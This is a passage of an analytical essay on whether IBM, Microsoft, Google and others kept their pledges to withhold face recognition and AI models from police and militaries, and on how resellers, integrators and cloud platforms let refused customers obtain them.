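Police face matching, the aim of the fifth stage, now has its own project, Strategic Facial Matching. The Home Office's *Strategic Facial Matching API and associated Services* (2024) described a new national service for law enforcement that would start with a basic version in spring 2024. The department chose an algorithm from the French company Idemia in an open competition and had the National Physical Laboratory test it. At certain settings the algorithm found the right person every time and returned no false matches for any demographic group, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. The algorithm from the German company Cognitec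 that police currently use with the Police National Database performed unevenly across sex, skin colour and age.

In *Police*, a written answer to Parliament in March 2026, the minister Jones (2026) put investment in the national system at £26 million and said police would test it in the coming months. That November, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced that from 2027 forces could begin to roll out a new algorithm for retrospective searches. The service for police that critics objected to in 2023 is therefore close to national use but has not reached it.

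None of these announcements names IBM, and its role in the new service is unclear. The 2023 award notice links the two projects by describing the platform's third stage as preparation for "Strategic Facial Matching for Law Enforcement". The 2024 notice, however, describes a project that delivers its own infrastructure and software. The Home Office's data protection assessments might show how the two projects are connected, but the ICO, Britain's information regulator, ruled in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2025) that the department could withhold them.

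Idemia, not IBM, supplies the face matching algorithm for the national service. If the service runs on IBM's platform, IBM is acting as an integrator, connecting Idemia's face recognition to police databases. The letter permits that, unless the police use the system for mass surveillance or another abuse that IBM said it would not condone.

IBM's promise has therefore held as worded. No one has shown that the company resumed selling its own general-purpose face recognition software. Anyone who relied on Padilla's version would reasonably say that the promise lapsed in June 2023, when IBM agreed to deliver a face matching system for law enforcement. The first reading is very hard to disprove because "general purpose" is undefined, so IBM can say that almost any system it builds for a particular customer falls outside the term.

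### How Microsoft turned its promise into access rules

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said the company would not supply American police departments until there was a national law "grounded in human rights". Congress has not passed such a law.

A lot of Microsoft's business with police fell outside Smith's promise. BuzzFeed News pointed out that Microsoft's software also powered the New York Police Department's Domain Awareness System, which combines street camera footage, licence plate photos and emergency call data. None of the companies had offered to withhold such products. Smith had also promised only that Microsoft would not sell face recognition to police departments, which left open whether they could use it through another company's product.

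In May 2021, when Amazon made its moratorium indefinite, Crockford and Takei wrote that Microsoft was now trailing its peers. That was harsh as a comparison of promises, because Smith had set no expiry date and Microsoft had nothing to extend. Their complaint about lobbying was stronger. Microsoft was trying to shape face recognition laws, often against the wishes of civil rights groups, while promising not to sell to the police until a law passed. A company in that position can help write the law that releases it from its promise. Even a weak law would release it, unless someone else judged whether the law was "grounded in human rights".

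Microsoft turned its promise into a product rule in stages. In June 2022 it published a new version of its Responsible AI Standard, its internal rules for building AI systems, and restricted access to the face recognition services on Azure, its cloud platform. New customers had to apply and state their intended use, and Microsoft approved only certain uses. Existing customers had a year to apply. The company also began to withdraw features that inferred a person's emotions, age or gender from a face, but kept basic face detection open to everyone.

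Amazon lets customers open a Rekognition account without vetting them first, so its moratorium depends on customers obeying the terms. Microsoft asks about the intended use before granting access, so a police department would have to hide its identity or purpose to get approved. The check is weaker after approval, because Microsoft then relies on customers to keep to the use they described.

By 2023 Microsoft stated on its website that company policy ruled out any use of Azure AI Face "by or for state or local police in the US", and a spokeswoman directed Wilding to this wording. The policy is broader than Smith's promise not to sell to police departments, because it covers any use by them or on their behalf. An integrator that runs Azure face matching for a city police force breaks the policy even if the force never deals with Microsoft.

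The same wording is narrower, or at least more explicit, about which police it covers. "State or local police" leaves out federal agencies, which Smith had declined to discuss when an interviewer pressed him in 2020. The wording also applies to a single service, whereas Smith had spoken of face recognition technology in general.

That second limit soon mattered, because general-purpose AI models were becoming able to interpret photographs. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure OpenAI service. In May 2024 it changed the service's usage policy to forbid face recognition by or for American police departments. The first version appeared to bar those departments from the service altogether, but Microsoft told the news site TechCrunch that this was an error and that the ban covered only face recognition.

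The 2024 terms also barred police everywhere from using real-time face recognition on mobile cameras, such as body cameras and dashboard cameras, to identify people in uncontrolled settings. This went beyond Smith's promise, which did not cover foreign police. The rule did not stop them from searching for a suspect in a still image or using fixed cameras.

Microsoft's best-documented dealings with customers outside the promise, including the attempted sale to the Drug Enforcement Administration, took place before Smith made the promise. In April 2019 Smith told a conference at Stanford University that the company had turned down a California police agency that wanted face recognition in officers' cars and body cameras. It had also refused to put the technology on cameras across the capital of a country that the monitoring group Freedom House rated "not free". He said that Microsoft had agreed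 to supply an American prison, where it considered the setting limited enough. Outsiders know of these case-by-case decisions mainly because Smith chose to describe them. Microsoft can still decide case by case for federal agencies and most foreign police work. In 2025 it cut off some services to an Israeli military unit under its general terms, but that decision concerned the surveillance of phone calls, not face recognition.

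Microsoft's promise has held, at least under the terms the company published in 2023 and 2024. It extended its ban on sales to cover use as well, and added a second product. Federal agencies are the most important customers the policy doesn't cover, but the promise, read naturally, didn't cover them either.

### What Google withheld and what it kept selling

Google's December 2018 promise used the same qualifier as IBM's, "general-purpose", but applied it to something more concrete, an API. A general-purpose face recognition API would let any cloud customer upload a set of faces and search it for a person, as Rekognition does. Outsiders can check whether Google sells one by looking at its product list.

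Google showed what it meant by "general-purpose" in 2019, when it released a tool that recognises celebrities in films and television programmes. The tool does one-to-many matching, but Google supplied the database and limited access to approved media companies. It also commissioned a human rights assessment from the consultancy BSR and let celebrities opt out. The tool was special-purpose in a way that matters to the people the promise was meant to protect, because a police department could not load arrest photos into it.

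Two other kinds of product fall outside the promise. Google's Vision service detects faces in an image and estimates traits such as apparent emotion, but does not identify the people. Google still stated in the documentation in 2025 that the service did not support recognising specific individuals. Google also uses face matching in its own consumer products. Google Photos groups pictures of the same person, and some Nest home cameras can recognise familiar visitors. Customers can match faces in their own photos and at their own front doors, but cannot build a search service on these products.

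Crockford and Takei wrote in 2021 that, as far as the ACLU knew, Google did not provide face recognition to police departments. When Google removed a commitment on surveillance from its AI principles in February 2025, it did not announce a reversal of the cloud decision. The promise therefore held at least into 2025, with exceptions that fit its original wording. But it gives outsiders little assurance about the future, because it lasts only until Google decides it has worked through its own policy questions. Google could launch a general-purpose face recognition service at any time without breaking the promise.

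### How the wording shaped the outcomes

IBM said it was leaving a market, Microsoft said it would wait for a law, and Google said it would withhold a product. The table shows the results of applying the two tests to each pledge.

| Company | Form of refusal | What the wording left open | Was the promise kept? | Did the police go without? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Leaving a market | Systems built for one customer; other vendors' software | Held as worded; lapsed in 2023 on the broader reading | No, routed around |
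| Microsoft | Waiting for a law | Federal agencies; most foreign police use | Held at least through 2024, with wider coverage | No, routed around |
| Google | Withholding a product | Face detection; celebrity recognition; its own consumer products | Held at least into 2025 | No, routed around |

Every row has the same entry in the last column because other suppliers served the police. British police forces mainly use software from companies including NEC, Cognitec and Idemia, according to POST, the research office that advises Parliament on science. American departments could also turn to NEC or Clearview AI.

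IBM's refusal sounded the most complete of the three but proved the easiest to work around. Although IBM stopped selling its own face matching technology, it kept its business of integrating components into larger systems, where the Home Office was already a customer. Its letter condemned the use of any vendor's technology for mass surveillance, racial profiling and human rights violations, but it did not name any customers that IBM would refuse or mention police searches for suspects. IBM could therefore integrate another company's algorithm for a police force and maintain, as Mufti did, that the work involved no such abuse. A commitment not to build face matching systems for law enforcement would have ruled out the fifth stage of the contract.

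Microsoft specified that it would refuse American police departments, so staff who review applications can apply the rule without debating what face recognition is for. Because the rule was so specific, the federal agencies and foreign police whom Smith left out in 2020 were still largely outside the rules four years later. Microsoft also tied its refusal to the passage of a law, so the refusal continues by default for as long as Congress does nothing, whereas Amazon had to choose publicly after a year between renewing its ban and resuming sales.

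Google's promise was the easiest to keep because it required no judgement about customers. Google does not sell the service, so it has no police accounts to investigate or contract terms to enforce. Such a promise also prevents the least, since the police never had the product.

The wording of the promises was not the only influence on what became of them. IBM's promise had the loosest wording, but IBM also had the largest known offer, £54.7 million from a government customer. Microsoft and Google gave up no existing revenue. Three companies are too few to separate the effect of wording from that of money.

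## How resellers, integrators and cloud platforms reach refused customers

The companies' promises on face recognition covered their own sales. But AI products often pass through several other firms before reaching a user, and each of those firms writes its own contracts. A customer refused by one company may therefore get the product from another.

### Who signs with whom

As a rule, a contract binds only those who sign it. A police force that buys software from a reseller has promised the developer nothing, so the developer has to impose its limits through the reseller. It can do so with a flow-down clause, in which the reseller agrees to include those limits in its own sales contracts. If the reseller sells to another firm instead of the final customer, the clause must also require that firm to pass the limits on.

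Long resale chains are common in government purchasing. AWS's *Distribution Seller Program Terms* (2021) describe one in which AWS sells cloud services to a distributor, the distributor sells them to an integrator or public-sector contractor, and that firm sells them to the final customer as part of a larger product. American agencies can also contract with AWS directly or use contracts held by its partners and resellers, according to a purchasing guide from the reseller Carahsoft.

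When the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't run the cloud that hosts it, the supply chain includes another company. Anthropic offers its Claude models through Amazon Bedrock, a service that provides models from many developers. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* describe Bedrock as an environment that Amazon Web Services hosts and manages. The table shows how Claude would reach an agency's staff in a hypothetical case where a contractor builds a tool on Bedrock and sells it to the agency.

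| Link | Contract | Limits that apply | Who can see the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic to AWS | A private agreement between the two companies | Whatever they negotiated | AWS runs the service and sends Anthropic usage data |
| Anthropic and AWS to the contractor | The contractor accepts Anthropic's terms for the model and AWS's terms for the platform | Both companies' usage policies | The contractor; AWS through automated checks |
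| Contractor to agency | A purchase contract | The contractor's terms, plus any limits it passes on | The agency; the contractor if it operates the tool |
| Agency to its staff and partners | Internal rules or a sharing agreement | Whatever the agency imposes | The agency |

Anthropic wrote the limits but knows the least about what the agency's staff do. In its September 2024 terms for Bedrock, Anthropic (2024) told customers it had no access to their prompts or the model's answers. AWS sent Anthropic usage data, such as a customer's request volume and alerts about harmful content. Anthropic could require AWS to suspend a customer for breaking the usage policy, but it asked customers only for "reasonable efforts" to make their own users comply. Its March 2024 terms for Google's cloud asked for the same (Anthropic, 2024). A contractor that copied the policy into its sales contract and never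 checked on the agency could argue that it had made such an effort.

### Amazon's terms for federal agencies

AWS has a standard document, the *Customer Access Terms*, for US federal agencies that get its services from a reseller or integrator, which it calls the "Provider". One version consists of a 2012 template with a 2016 acceptable use policy attached. It works as follows:

1. The agency signs a contract with the Provider and uses AWS "solely as a sublicensee of Provider". AWS owes the agency no service, and the agency must take any claim for damages to the Provider.
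2. The agency also accepts AWS's access terms. It may keep using the service only if it follows AWS's Service Terms and acceptable use policy. If the Provider's contract is inconsistent with the access terms, the access terms prevail between the agency and AWS.
3. The agency must ensure that anyone who uses the service through it, whom AWS calls an "End User", follows the same rules. If it learns that an End User has broken them, it must cut off that user immediately.
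4. AWS may suspend the account if it determines that the agency or an End User has broken the Service Terms or the use policy. It must notify the agency's contracting officer in writing and restore access once they have resolved the problem.

This flow-down clause is well made because the agency accepts the Service Terms as AWS may update them "from time to time", so a limit that AWS adds later applies without a new signature. Although the template is older than Rekognition, the moratorium that AWS added to its Service Terms in June 2020 would bind an agency that had signed the template years before.

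The definition of an End User is also broad, covering anyone who uses the service through the agency "directly or indirectly". The FBI bought Rekognition from a third party. If it did so on terms like these, a city police department with access through the bureau would be an End User. The FBI would have to stop the department from matching faces in criminal investigations, even if the moratorium left the FBI itself free to match them.

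Enforcement is much weaker than the wording suggests. AWS reserves the right to investigate misuse but states that it does not "assume the obligation" to do so. The agency must report violations and cut off offenders, but only once it becomes aware of them, and it has little reason to look for them. The Provider may also give the agency keys to the Provider's own AWS account, so AWS's records could show a contractor's name even when an agency is doing the searching.

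Resellers can also change a developer's terms before they reach the customer. A rider from the government reseller DLT incorporates Amazon's terms into sales to federal, state and local bodies, but only as far as they are consistent with public-sector law. Its example is the Anti-Deficiency Act, which stops federal agencies from committing money that Congress has not provided. Such laws mostly affect payment and liability, so a ban on face matching would probably still apply, but the agency and the developer may disagree about which limits the law has removed.

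### Flock and VIDIZMO

A restriction can't pass down to a reseller's customers if the developer never wrote it into a contract. Flock Safety sells American police a network of cameras that read licence plates. Garrett Langley, who runs the company, has promised to keep face recognition out of its devices. Like Google's 2018 pledge, this is a promise to withhold a product, and it covers the company's own equipment.

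The promise is narrower than a passerby might think. Flock's software already lets police search for people by typing a description, sometimes across many hundreds of cameras at once, 404 Media reported. The search does not match faces to names.

Another company has offered to add that step. *Surveillance Company Tells Cops It Wants to Add Facial Recognition to Flock* (Koebler, 2026) describes a sales email to Michael Adams, deputy police chief of Johnson City, Tennessee, from VIDIZMO, a video analysis firm that began offering face recognition to police in 2026. VIDIZMO pitched a platform that would combine Flock data with footage from Axon body cameras, so that investigators could search all of it "by face, vehicle, or object in seconds". The email was dated 11 May and quoted a price "from just $127 per user per month", according to *VIDIZMO Pitches Facial Recognition on Flock Camera Data*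 (Bot Mutiny, 2026). A local campaign group, DeFlock Johnson City, obtained the email through a public records request.

The email is evidence of an offer, but the police department said it did not take a call with the company. VIDIZMO's chief executive, Nadeem Khan, told Koebler the firm had not yet run face recognition on Flock footage. Nor had it built the tool to export the footage to its own platform, although it advertised that capability online. Khan said VIDIZMO "would love to do the integration".

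A police department could take its own footage to a second vendor without the involvement of Flock or a reseller of its products. Khan explained that an agency could import clips "that it has exported under its own authorized access", and that Flock had been neither involved nor informed. Langley's promise limits what Flock puts in its cameras. To stop the department, Flock would need to forbid police, in its customer contracts, from running exported footage through anyone's face recognition. Flock and Axon did not respond to 404 Media's requests for comment.

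Khan argued that Flock should offer face recognition itself, with proper safeguards. He said that VIDIZMO's own system requires a case number for each search and records what users do. If police are going to search the footage by face anyway, Flock could set the rules for a feature it built but not for VIDIZMO's. That argument depends on how often police would find a replacement if Flock refused, and Khan was trying to sell them one. The replacement did not exist when his company sent the email, and the police department did not pursue it.

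Koebler (2026), in *Surveillance Finds a Way*, drew the opposite conclusion, that surveillance companies can't be trusted to regulate themselves because "one company's red line is another company's business opportunity". The privacy expert Chris Gilliard went further and called Flock's statements about its own capabilities "to some degree irrelevant", because the company had already built the infrastructure. His point is strong here because Flock refuses to supply the matching software, which police can buy from others, but still supplies the camera network, which is much harder to replace.

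### Claude and the arms maker Rafael

A developer's terms can apply to customers who buy through a cloud platform and still go unenforced. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, a page of terms for the models on its platform, describes Claude as "sold by Anthropic". Anyone who uses Claude there agrees directly with Anthropic to follow its terms, including its usage policy, even though AWS runs the service.

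Rafael Advanced Defense Systems, an Israeli state-owned maker of missiles, bombs and drones, obtained access to Claude this way. The Intercept's *As Israel Bombed Gaza, Amazon Did Business With Its Bomb-Makers* (2025) drew on internal Amazon documents, including financial data and emails. In 2024 Rafael sought to test generative AI on Bedrock with both Claude and Amazon's Titan model. The documents indicate that it was able to buy access to both models but do not show what it did with them.

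Anthropic's usage policy forbade customers to "produce, modify, design, or illegally acquire weapons", but it did not exclude arms makers as customers. The Intercept found it unclear how a company that exists to make weapons could comply. Rafael presumably has office work that the policy allowed, such as processing invoices and translating contracts. The purchase alone therefore does not prove a breach, though it was a good reason to ask what Rafael wanted the model for.

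Anthropic did not answer questions about Rafael or about whether a weapons company may use Claude. Its spokesperson said the service was available in most countries under the standard policy, which users had to follow. Amazon declined to comment, and Rafael did not respond.

Under its September 2024 terms, Anthropic could not have read Rafael's prompts to find out. AWS ran automated checks on Bedrock, but according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, these looked for violations of AWS's acceptable use policy, and no human reviewed what users typed. The version of that policy attached to the federal access terms bans "harmful" uses in general but does not mention weapons. AWS gives content that incites violence as an example of what the checks detect. An engineer's question about a missile guidance system might break Anthropic's policy but be classified by AWS's system as an ordinary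 engineering question.

AWS also had little incentive to question this customer. The Intercept (2024) reported that Rafael was on a list of bodies required to use Project Nimbus, the Israeli government's cloud contract with Google and Amazon. A body that wanted to buy elsewhere had to ask two government committees for an exemption, and the contract required both companies to serve Rafael. Google and Amazon had agreed to disregard their own terms of service to win the $1.2 billion deal, according to a joint investigation republished by Pearls and Irritations as *‘No restrictions’ and a secret ‘wink’*. It is unclear whether that concession affected Anthropic's policy, which Amazon had no right to waive. But Anthropic depended on Amazon to provide usage data and carry out any suspension, while Amazon had a contractual duty to keep supplying Rafael.

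### OpenAI's models through Microsoft

Until January 2024, OpenAI banned the use of its models for "military and warfare". Microsoft, its largest investor, also sold those models through the Azure OpenAI service. Customers of that service signed with Microsoft and accepted Microsoft's usage policies instead of OpenAI's.

Microsoft began selling GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to defence customers in June 2023, according to The Intercept's *U.S. Military Makes First Confirmed OpenAI Purchase for War-Fighting Forces* (2024). That October, in a presentation at a Pentagon training seminar in Los Angeles, a Microsoft employee suggested using DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, to make pictures for training battle management systems. Commanders use these systems to follow a battle and direct fire.

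For *Microsoft Pitched OpenAI's DALL-E as Battlefield Tool for U.S. Military* (2024), The Intercept asked both companies about the presentation. Microsoft replied that the idea was only a potential use, that it had not begun such work, and that its own policies would apply if the Pentagon used an OpenAI tool through a Microsoft contract. OpenAI said that it had no part in the presentation, had sold nothing to the Defense Department and had no partnerships with defence agencies for such purposes. OpenAI's statements could all be true even while Microsoft was offering OpenAI's models to the military.

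Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban* recounts a March 2026 WIRED report that the Pentagon experimented with Azure OpenAI in 2023, while OpenAI's ban was in force. WIRED attributed this to unnamed sources. A Microsoft spokesperson confirmed to WIRED that the service became available to the US government in 2023 under Microsoft's terms, but did not say when the Pentagon got access. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft immediately answered Gizmodo.

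If those sources are right, the Pentagon got around OpenAI's ban, probably without breaking any contract. The military had agreed to Microsoft's policies, and Microsoft openly promoted military uses of AI. OpenAI could have prevented this by requiring Microsoft to impose the ban on its own customers. The companies' licensing agreement would show whether OpenAI tried, but Microsoft had invested at least $10 billion in OpenAI, which gave it a strong bargaining position. When OpenAI dropped the ban, two of the experts whom The Intercept (2024) consulted pointed to the company's close partnership with Microsoft, a major defence contractor that resold OpenAI's software.

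A platform can also add its own limits, as Microsoft did when it banned police face recognition through Azure OpenAI. The outcome depends on whose policy the customer accepts, which in this case was Microsoft's.

OpenAI's role remained hard to see after the ban ended. In September 2024 US Africa Command, which runs American military operations across most of the continent, sought to buy less than $15 million of Azure services and described "OpenAI tools" as essential to its mission. When The Intercept asked about the purchase, OpenAI said that it had no partnership with the command and referred questions to Microsoft. Fortune (2024) observed that contracts naming another firm as the main contractor may obscure OpenAI's work. *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (2025) shows that by April 2025 Microsoft was offering the models for top-secret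 work, where outsiders have even less chance of learning what an agency does with them.

### When an integrator uses only part of a system

Integrators create another difficulty because they can give each supplier a task that looks harmless by itself. In early 2026 OpenAI joined a team led by the defence software company Applied Intuition, which was competing in a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms that obey spoken orders. OpenAI's models would turn spoken commands into digital instructions, according to a document described in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*. OpenAI said this was consistent with its usage policy.

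Converting speech into instructions is an ordinary use of a language model, and OpenAI can fairly say that its model neither flies the drones nor picks their targets, but the drones would still act on the model's output. In the DALL-E case, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman rejected a similar distinction between making training images for military software and using that software in combat. She called it "spurious" because the supplier contributes to preparation for war either way.

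Her objection is persuasive if a limit is meant to keep the developer out of weapons altogether. If it is meant only to stop a model from making decisions it makes badly, the division of tasks matters a great deal. A usage policy has to state which aim it serves. Otherwise an integrator can comply with the limit on every component and still build a system that the developer would have refused to build.

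### Why published weights are the limiting case

In every case so far, someone could switch off the service. Some developers give up that control by publishing a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its answers. Anyone with suitable computers can then download the model and run it without an account. The developer can forbid a use in the licence and sue users who ignore it, but it cannot withdraw access because they already have a complete copy.

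Bedrock offers both closed models, such as Claude, and models with downloadable weights, such as Qwen, a family developed by the Chinese company Alibaba. AWS itself sells Qwen, and customers agree to licences that AWS links to on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish weights. A customer that AWS cut off for misusing Claude would lose access to it on Bedrock, but if AWS also cut off the customer's use of Qwen, the customer could follow the licence link and download the model from Hugging Face.

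Enforcing a licence is also harder than enforcing a contract for a service. The developer receives no usage data from a copy running on someone else's computers, so it must rely on leaks, journalists or the violator's own boasts to learn of a violation. It may not know who has the copy, since downloaders can pass the files on. A requirement to include the licence with every copy is a kind of flow-down clause, but no one along the chain can suspend anyone else's access.

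Some developers don't restrict how their models are used. The Chinese lab DeepSeek published its R1 model under the MIT licence, a software licence with no list of forbidden uses. Such a list has some effect on large companies and public bodies whose lawyers read licences, and it makes the developer's position clear. But a military unit or criminal group that is willing to ignore the list can do so without losing access to the model.

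The developer still controls its next model. If it withholds the new weights, a refused customer would be left with a copy that falls behind as other models improve. But the copy would take time to fall behind, and withholding the weights would also deny the new model to every other user of open weights.

### Terms that close the gaps and what they cost

Sellers have closed some of these gaps for hosted models. Between September 2024 and August 2025, Anthropic changed the terms that Bedrock customers accept to ban reselling Claude without its express approval and to require that customers' users comply, where the earlier terms asked only for "reasonable efforts". Requiring approval helps Anthropic know who its resellers are but does little to stop illicit resale. In June 2026, AWS changed its own terms so that it could notify Anthropic of metadata (information about a request, such as when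 a customer sent it) in requests to Anthropic's models, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks such changes.

NOTUS's *Pentagon Broadens AI Tools to Include ChatGPT and Grok* reports that OpenAI says it can enforce the limits in one of its Pentagon agreements because it keeps control of its safety systems. OpenAI also relies on supplying its models through the cloud rather than installing them on weapons or other devices. The customer therefore never holds a copy of the model, as it would if OpenAI published the weights.

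For each gap, the table lists a term that would close it. The drawbacks are mostly inferred from what each term takes away from the buyer or the intermediary.

| Gap | Term that closes it | Cost to the seller |
|---|---|---|
| No clause covers what the customer does with exported data | A ban on using the data with the refused technology, which every later buyer must also accept | Customers who consider the data their own may choose another vendor |
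| Unknown firms resell the product | No resale without the developer's approval | Fewer sales channels and slower deals |
| The intermediary does not enforce the limits | The developer may see usage records, question the customer and order a suspension | Staff to review the records, and the loss of customers who want secrecy |
| The platform's policy replaces the developer's | The developer's limits apply wherever they are stricter | A worse deal with the platform, or no deal |
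| An integrator gives the developer only a harmless-looking part | The developer approves each project after seeing the plan for the whole system | Lost orders, especially for secret projects |
| The customer holds a copy of the model | Access through the cloud only | Customers who must work offline, and developers who build on open weights |

Adding a prohibition is easy until a customer objects to it. Rights to inspect and suspend are harder to add because they conflict with what cloud companies sell. AWS advertised that nobody would read Bedrock customers' prompts, which matters to hospitals and banks as much as to arms makers. ConductAtlas rated even the 2026 change, which concerned metadata, as negative for users.

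Suspension can also hurt customers who have done nothing wrong. Under the federal access terms, AWS suspends the account through which the agency gets its service, and that account may belong to the Provider. If the Provider serves several agencies from the same account, AWS might have to cut them all off to stop one of them, and it would lose their payments during the suspension.

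## Competitors who kept selling and what a refusal costs

A customer refused by one developer can still buy from a competitor, even when a flow-down clause stops it from getting the developer's product through a reseller. When campaigners asked Amazon in 2018 to stop selling Rekognition to police, Matt Wood, who ran AI at AWS, replied that AWS was not the only provider of such services, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon responds to call to stop marketing facial recognition to police*. The argument is that if police will get the technology anyway, a refusal costs the company money and protects nobody. Its strength depends on who else was selling and how much the refusing company would have sold.

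### Police suppliers before and after the pledges

The companies that made pledges in June 2020 had a small share of the police market. Clare Garvie, a Georgetown University researcher who tracked police use of face recognition, found only two US agencies using or testing Amazon's Rekognition that year. Menegus reported in *Defense of Amazon's face recognition tool undermined* that Amazon had acknowledged only one police client.

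Less famous companies met most of the demand. Clearview AI, which lets police search photos collected from the public internet, had 2,400 police customers in the United States and Canada, according to *Tech Giants Face Off With Police*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. The Japanese electronics company NEC licensed its software to 20 law enforcement agencies. Idemia worked with the New York Police Department and the State Department, while Ayonix, iOmniscient and Herta Security each had a handful of American agencies as customers. Rank One, an American developer, supplied matching algorithms for police systems.

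Amazon's two agencies equal less than 0.1% of Clearview's customer count. This comparison is only a rough guide to market share, because one busy department can run more searches than a hundred small ones, and Amazon would not say which departments used its software.

Customer counts also miss police departments that rely on other agencies for face recognition. Charles Wynn, the police chief of Chino Valley, Arizona, learned that his department was on BuzzFeed's list of Clearview users. He said it had no face recognition software and sent any cases that needed it to the state's public safety department or a regional intelligence network, according to Reason (2021).

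None of the larger suppliers joined the pledges, and federal spending on Clearview has grown since. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) paid the company $224,000 for licences in August 2020, two months after the pledges, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI wins biometrics contract with U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement*. *Here's the tech powering ICE's deportation crackdown* reports that ICE spent nearly $800,000 in 2023 and $1.1 million in September 2024. In September 2025 it committed $3.75 million, about 17 times the 2020 figure, under a contract worth up to $9,225,000, according to the procurement record in 404 Media's *ICE spends millions on Clearview AI face recognition*. The new contract covers child sexual exploitation cases and assaults on law enforcement officers.

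Other federal purchases have been smaller. Biometric Update's *Trump administration expands facial recognition while erasing oversight policy* lists an $18,000 licence for the FBI, a $75,000 order from the US Army, and agreements with the Marshals Service and Customs and Border Protection (CBP). CBP also arranged a one-year contract for 15 licences that give its staff access to more than 60 billion images, FedScoop reported. The price was $225,000, or $15,000 a licence, according to FeedBagel's *CBP Signs $225,000 Contract with Clearview AI for Facial Recognition Technology*.

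The FBI's list of AI uses grew from 19 entries in 2024 to 50 in 2025, according to FedScoop's *FBI expands AI-powered biometric, facial recognition capabilities, inventory shows*. About five of the new projects generate investigative leads from suggested facial matches and other data, and four of these were already in operation when the Justice Department published the list in early 2026. But the list is a poor measure of growth, because its three clearly labelled face recognition entries all have 2025 start dates, although the bureau had reportedly used the technology for years. The department also withheld some entries, according to FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*. The list doesn't show which vendors replaced which either, because the department does not name the outside vendors that built all but one of the FBI's high-impact systems.

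NEC kept selling abroad as well. Its software supports a live face recognition trial that police in Western Australia began in June 2026 from a marked van (McConvey, 2026, *Western Australia privacy commissioner not consulted on police facial recognition trial*). Police in Edmonton, Canada, use another NEC product to search arrest photos and say that hundreds of agencies worldwide do the same (Edmonton Police Service, *Facial Recognition*).

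These sales show that police had alternatives to Rekognition, but not that the alternatives replaced it, since demand for Clearview would probably have grown even without Amazon's promise.

### How much one refusal reduces use

If the refusing company would have supplied a share *s* of all police searches, and the replacement rate is *r*, its refusal reduces total use by *s* × (1 − *r*). For example, with invented numbers, if a company with 2% of the market refuses to sell and police replace 90% of the searches it would have supplied, total use falls by 2% × 10%, or 0.2%. That is two searches in every thousand.

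A company with 2% of the market can't reduce use by more than 2% by refusing to sell, even if police don't replace its product. Defenders of Amazon's moratorium therefore have to show both that few departments switched to a rival and that Amazon would have won a larger share. The second claim is plausible because Rekognition was cheap, any department could open an account, and Amazon already sold cloud services to government. Its use might have grown from two agencies in 2020 to hundreds by 2025.

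No one has measured the replacement rate for Rekognition. A researcher could start by comparing the number of searches at the Washington County sheriff's office before and after the moratorium. The rate was probably high across the market, because several vendors sell software that searches a department's own arrest photos, as Rekognition did for Washington County. A department without a vendor can also ask a larger agency to run the search, as Chino Valley did.

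The rate would probably be lower if Clearview refused, because a rival would need a similar collection of images as well as good matching software. According to Biometric Update's *ICE prepares sole-source facial recognition deal with Clearview AI*, ICE gave notice that it intended to buy from Clearview without competition, under a rule for cases where only one vendor is reasonably available. The size of Clearview's collection supports ICE's use of the rule, although an agency that wants to skip a tender has a reason to exaggerate how unusual its preferred vendor is. If a company like this had 30% of the market and police could replace only half of its searches (invented numbers again), its refusal would reduce use by 15%, or 75 times as much as in the first example.

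The formula also counts every search as equal. A department that uses NEC instead of Rekognition can run the same kind of search on the same arrest photos, but one that switches to Clearview searches billions of images, including those of people who have never been arrested. The number of searches might stay the same while many more people become possible suspects in each one.

### When a company stops refusing

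A company that refuses to sell gives up profit, but its reputation improves, employees who object to the product stay, and it avoids the lawsuits and scandals that a wrongful arrest could bring. In a simple model, the company reviews its refusal every year and continues as long as these benefits outweigh the lost profit.

The benefit of refusing tends to shrink as protests fade and journalists move on, while the profit forgone tends to grow as the technology improves and more customers want it. The table uses invented numbers, which could be millions of dollars a year. The benefit starts at 6 and falls by 20% a year, and the profit forgone starts at 2 and grows by 30% a year.

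| Year | Benefit of refusing | Profit forgone | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 2.0 | Keep refusing |
| 1 | 4.8 | 2.6 | Keep refusing |
| 2 | 3.8 | 3.4 | Keep refusing |
| 3 | 3.1 | 4.4 | Sell |

The benefit of refusing starts at 6, three times the profit forgone, but the refusal lapses in year three. Doubling the initial benefit to 12 would delay the lapse by only one year. The refusal would last until year five if either the benefit stayed at 6 or the profit forgone stayed at 2. In this model, the strength of feeling at the announcement matters less than how fast it fades and how fast the market grows.

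The model leaves out the embarrassment of breaking a public promise, which could lead a company to keep refusing after the refusal no longer benefits it. It also treats the company as a single decision-maker, though a sales team may want a contract that the public relations staff would turn down.

The model fits the pledges of 2018 to 2020 reasonably well. Google and Microsoft had no existing police revenue to lose and kept their promises, while IBM took the Home Office contract. Amazon kept its ban long after the protests, which fits the model only if the profit it gave up stayed small or a reversal would have hurt the company. But outsiders can't see either quantity, so they can make the model fit almost any outcome.

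The model and the formula suggest why lasting refusals often achieve little. A company with a tiny market share can afford to keep refusing because it gives up little profit, but its refusal also prevents few searches. A dominant supplier could prevent many more, but it has much more profit to lose. Axon, the largest American supplier of police body cameras, is therefore a better test of the model than Amazon.

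### Axon's pause

Axon, formerly called Taser, had a clear commercial reason to add face recognition to its body cameras. Cameras were getting cheaper and competition was growing, so the company had begun selling police departments subscriptions to software for storing and managing data. NPR's *Body camera maker weighs adding facial recognition technology* (2018) reported that real-time face recognition could help Axon sell those subscriptions.

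Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, said on an earnings call in 2018 that facial recognition was too inaccurate to support operational decisions, according to Biometric Update's *Axon CEO says facial recognition not accurate enough for police body cameras*. A refusal at that point would have cost Axon little, because the product did not yet work well enough to sell.

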